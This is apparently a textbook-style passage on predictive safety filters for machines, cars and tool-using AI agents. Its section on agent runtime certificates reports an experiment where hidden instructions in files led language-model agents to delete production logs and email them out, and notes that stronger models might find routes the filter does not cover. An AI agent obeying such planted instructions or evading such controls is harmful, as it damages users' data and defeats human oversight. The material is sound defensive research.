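### Why the rest of an old plan is enough

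The filter may find no new plan at some step, either because none of the required length exists or because the search fails. The machine is still safe as long as the model is exact and the filter found a plan at the start.

1. Suppose that the filter's last plan was $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$, with the states $x_0, \dots, x_N$. All these states are permitted, and $x_N$ is in $S$.
2. The machine applies $u_0$. Since the model is exact, it arrives at $x_1$.
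3. From $x_1$, the remaining inputs $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ lead through $x_2, \dots, x_{N-1}$ to $x_N$. The filter has already checked all these states and inputs, so the remainder is a verified plan with $N-1$ steps.
4. Whenever the filter finds no new plan, the machine takes the next step of this remainder. It reaches $S$ after at most $N-1$ such steps, and there the known controller takes over.

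At every step, the machine therefore has a verified plan or is in $S$, so it never enters a forbidden state. The last column of the table shows the remainders for the car.

In traffic, other road users also move between checks. The old manoeuvre remains safe because it avoids every place they could lawfully have reached, and their actual movements can only rule out some of those places. A failed search can therefore make the ride slower and less comfortable, but not less safe. The optimisation program failed 14 times on the recorded drive, and the only result would have been unnecessary braking.

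### Why the emergency plan needs feedback

As with factory parts, the proof assumes an exact model. If the brakes in the example deliver only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 11.1 metres to stop from 10 m/s and overshoots the line by 1.1 metres. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution because it allows the machine to exceed its limits. It steers the machine back towards states from which the ordinary filter works. This helps if a brief violation is tolerable, but not if the violation is a collision.

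Small errors also build up over a plan. Suppose a machine's state changes according to

$$x' = 1.2x + u + w,$$

where $u$ is the input and $w$ is an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The planner computes the planned states as if $w$ were always zero. If the machine carries out the planned inputs exactly, its error $e$ (the difference between the actual and planned states) becomes $1.2e + w$ at each step. After $n$ steps it can be as large as

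$$0.1\,(1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^{n-1}) = 0.5\,(1.2^n - 1).$$

Now suppose the machine measures its state at every step and subtracts $0.7e$ from the planned input. The error then becomes $0.5e + w$ and never exceeds $0.2\,(1 - 0.5^n)$.

| Steps | Largest error with fixed inputs | Largest error with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.60 | just under 0.20 |
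| 20 | 18.67 | just under 0.20 |

If an obstacle is at a distance of 1 from the planned path, the fixed inputs are guaranteed to avoid it for only six steps. With feedback, the same path is safe for any number of steps. A fallback plan with feedback fixes the path in advance, but its inputs depend on what the machine measures along the way, so it is not open-loop.

Feedback is unnecessary when the machine's own motion shrinks errors. If the factor in the equation were 0.5 instead of 1.2, fixed inputs would have the same error limit of 0.2 without any sensor. The gripper's jaws shrank errors in the angle of factory parts by turning them from many starting angles to a single one. A car's brakes shrink errors in speed, because a stopped car has speed zero whatever its speed was before, but they don't shrink errors in position.

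Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for errors by planning with limits tighter than the real ones, and they tighten them further for later steps. In the example, their formula gives exactly the margins in the last column. They tested the filter in a simulation of a learning program that had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without passing the top by more than 5 degrees. At the end of each 20-step plan, the limits were about 38% tighter than the real ones. The program succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, but it broke the limits when run without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The formal guarantee holds with a chosen probability, because the program estimates the model from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies such filters to probabilistic neural network models.

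### Errors in measuring the state

Measurement errors make feedback less accurate. If each measurement in the example may be wrong by up to $m$, the correction is wrong by up to $0.7m$, and the error limit rises from 0.2 to $0.2 + 1.4m$. For $m = 0.1$ the limit is 0.34, still far below the error of 3.2 that fixed inputs could reach after ten steps if the starting state were also uncertain by 0.1. But with an obstacle at a distance of 1, the guarantee fails once $m$ exceeds about 0.57.

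Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter assumes that the current state is known. When the state is only partly observable, the filter has to check the fallback plan, including its feedback, from every state that fits the measurements. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, did this for an automated car. Their check allowed for sensor noise, disturbances and a partly unknown starting state, and they demonstrated it in test drives. The guarantee covers only errors within the limits that the engineers put into the model, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom the sensors miss entirely.

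### A risk limit for agents that call tools

Software agents have no equations of motion, so Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the agents' logs to build a filter that limits the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task.

An engineer first chooses a few true-or-false facts to define the state, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, or has already made a destructive call. The actions are types of tool call. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. The model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

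The logs give only approximate probabilities for the results of each call. Baheri and Wei therefore keep every set of probabilities that is reasonably consistent with the counts. For example, suppose the model has 100 combinations of state and call, each with two possible results and 4,000 observations. At 95% confidence for all of them together, each probability may differ from the observed frequency by about 0.03. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the filter allows for any probabilities among the results the engineer listed as possible.

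Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest possible probability of harm within $k$ calls from state $s$. It is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 after HALT. For other states, $V_0(s)$ is 0, and

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \max_q \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the calls that the filter permits in $s$, and $q$ over the probabilities that the logs do not rule out. The formula assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step. No language model can do worse than that, whatever it has read and however it chooses. The limit therefore covers every agent behind the filter, and a company can replace the model without recalculating it.

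A program builds the filter by first permitting every call in every state. It then forbids one call in one state at a time until the risk from the starting state is below the chosen limit, keeping a route to the goal open where possible. The risk always falls below the limit eventually, because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. In one test, the filter guaranteed a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then built 200 filters from separate sets of logs, 100 at each of two sizes, and the true risk was within the guarantee for all of them.

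Their second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. The researchers built the filter from the logs of a simple scripted agent that had never done anything dangerous, then put language models behind it. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the results for the scripted agent and for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, at their most predictable setting.

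| Agent | Harmful runs, no filter | Harmful runs, filter | Completed, no filter | Completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter prevented harm in all 1,050 runs, including those from three repeats of the experiment with less predictable settings. The 3B model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. It completed more tasks with the filter because, when the filter blocked that call and prompted it again, the model went back and got the confirmation. The 1.5B model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted it.

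A simpler filter treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, so it gave the dangerous calls, which had never occurred, a probability of zero. It forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but an agent that tried to cause harm succeeded every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, and the scripted agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

These models are small by current standards. Stronger ones might find routes to harm that the engineer's facts don't describe and the guarantee doesn't cover. If the facts leave out something important, the same call in the same state may have different results depending on what happened earlier. Baheri and Wei can test for this but can't rule it out. In the file system, the largest difference they measured between histories was 0.08, which could easily be chance. By their formula, a real difference of that size could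 raise the guaranteed risk over ten calls by as much as 40 percentage points.

Unlike a fixed list of tool calls, this filter lets the model choose its next call after reading untrusted text. It limits which calls the model can make in each state, but it does not guarantee that the task gets done.

### When stopping is unsafe

Every method in this section assumes that the agent has somewhere safe to stop. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe in every state where harm has not already happened. Pek and Althoff developed the car system at TUM, which promised in its announcement that the car comes to "a safe stop" in emergencies (TUM, 2020). Harold Thimbleby replied in the Science Media Centre's collection that a stationary car is often not safe, for example on a British motorway. McDermid added that a car that often slows down or stops would be a nuisance and might be dangerous.

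Pek's system partly addresses this by excluding junctions from the places where the car may stop. But its model assumes that following vehicles keep a lawful distance, so hard braking counts as safe even if a careless driver is close behind. The system therefore guarantees that the car won't be legally responsible for a collision, but one could still happen.

For other machines, switching off may be dangerous. For example, an upright pendulum falls if its motor stops, while one hanging down stays there. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore define the terminal safe set as slow movement near the hanging position, so the filter allows upward movement only while it can still bring the pendulum back down.

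Software has similar states. Suppose an agent moves money in two calls, first withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another. Halting is safe before the first call and after the second, but halting between them leaves the money in neither account.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) avoids the assumption by treating a state as safe only if the agent can act from then on in a way that never leads to failure. One of its algorithms starts by marking every failure state. It then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are safe. Given a complete table of states and actions, this takes time proportional to the size of the table. The agent must see which state it is in, or else it needs one action that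 is safe in every state it might be in.

In the money example, staying halted between the two calls is a failure. If the agent can always return the money to the first account, the state between the calls is safe because the agent has a fallback plan. If both the payment and the return might fail permanently, the algorithm marks that state as unsafe. A filter would then have to block the withdrawal, since that is the last point at which halting does no harm.
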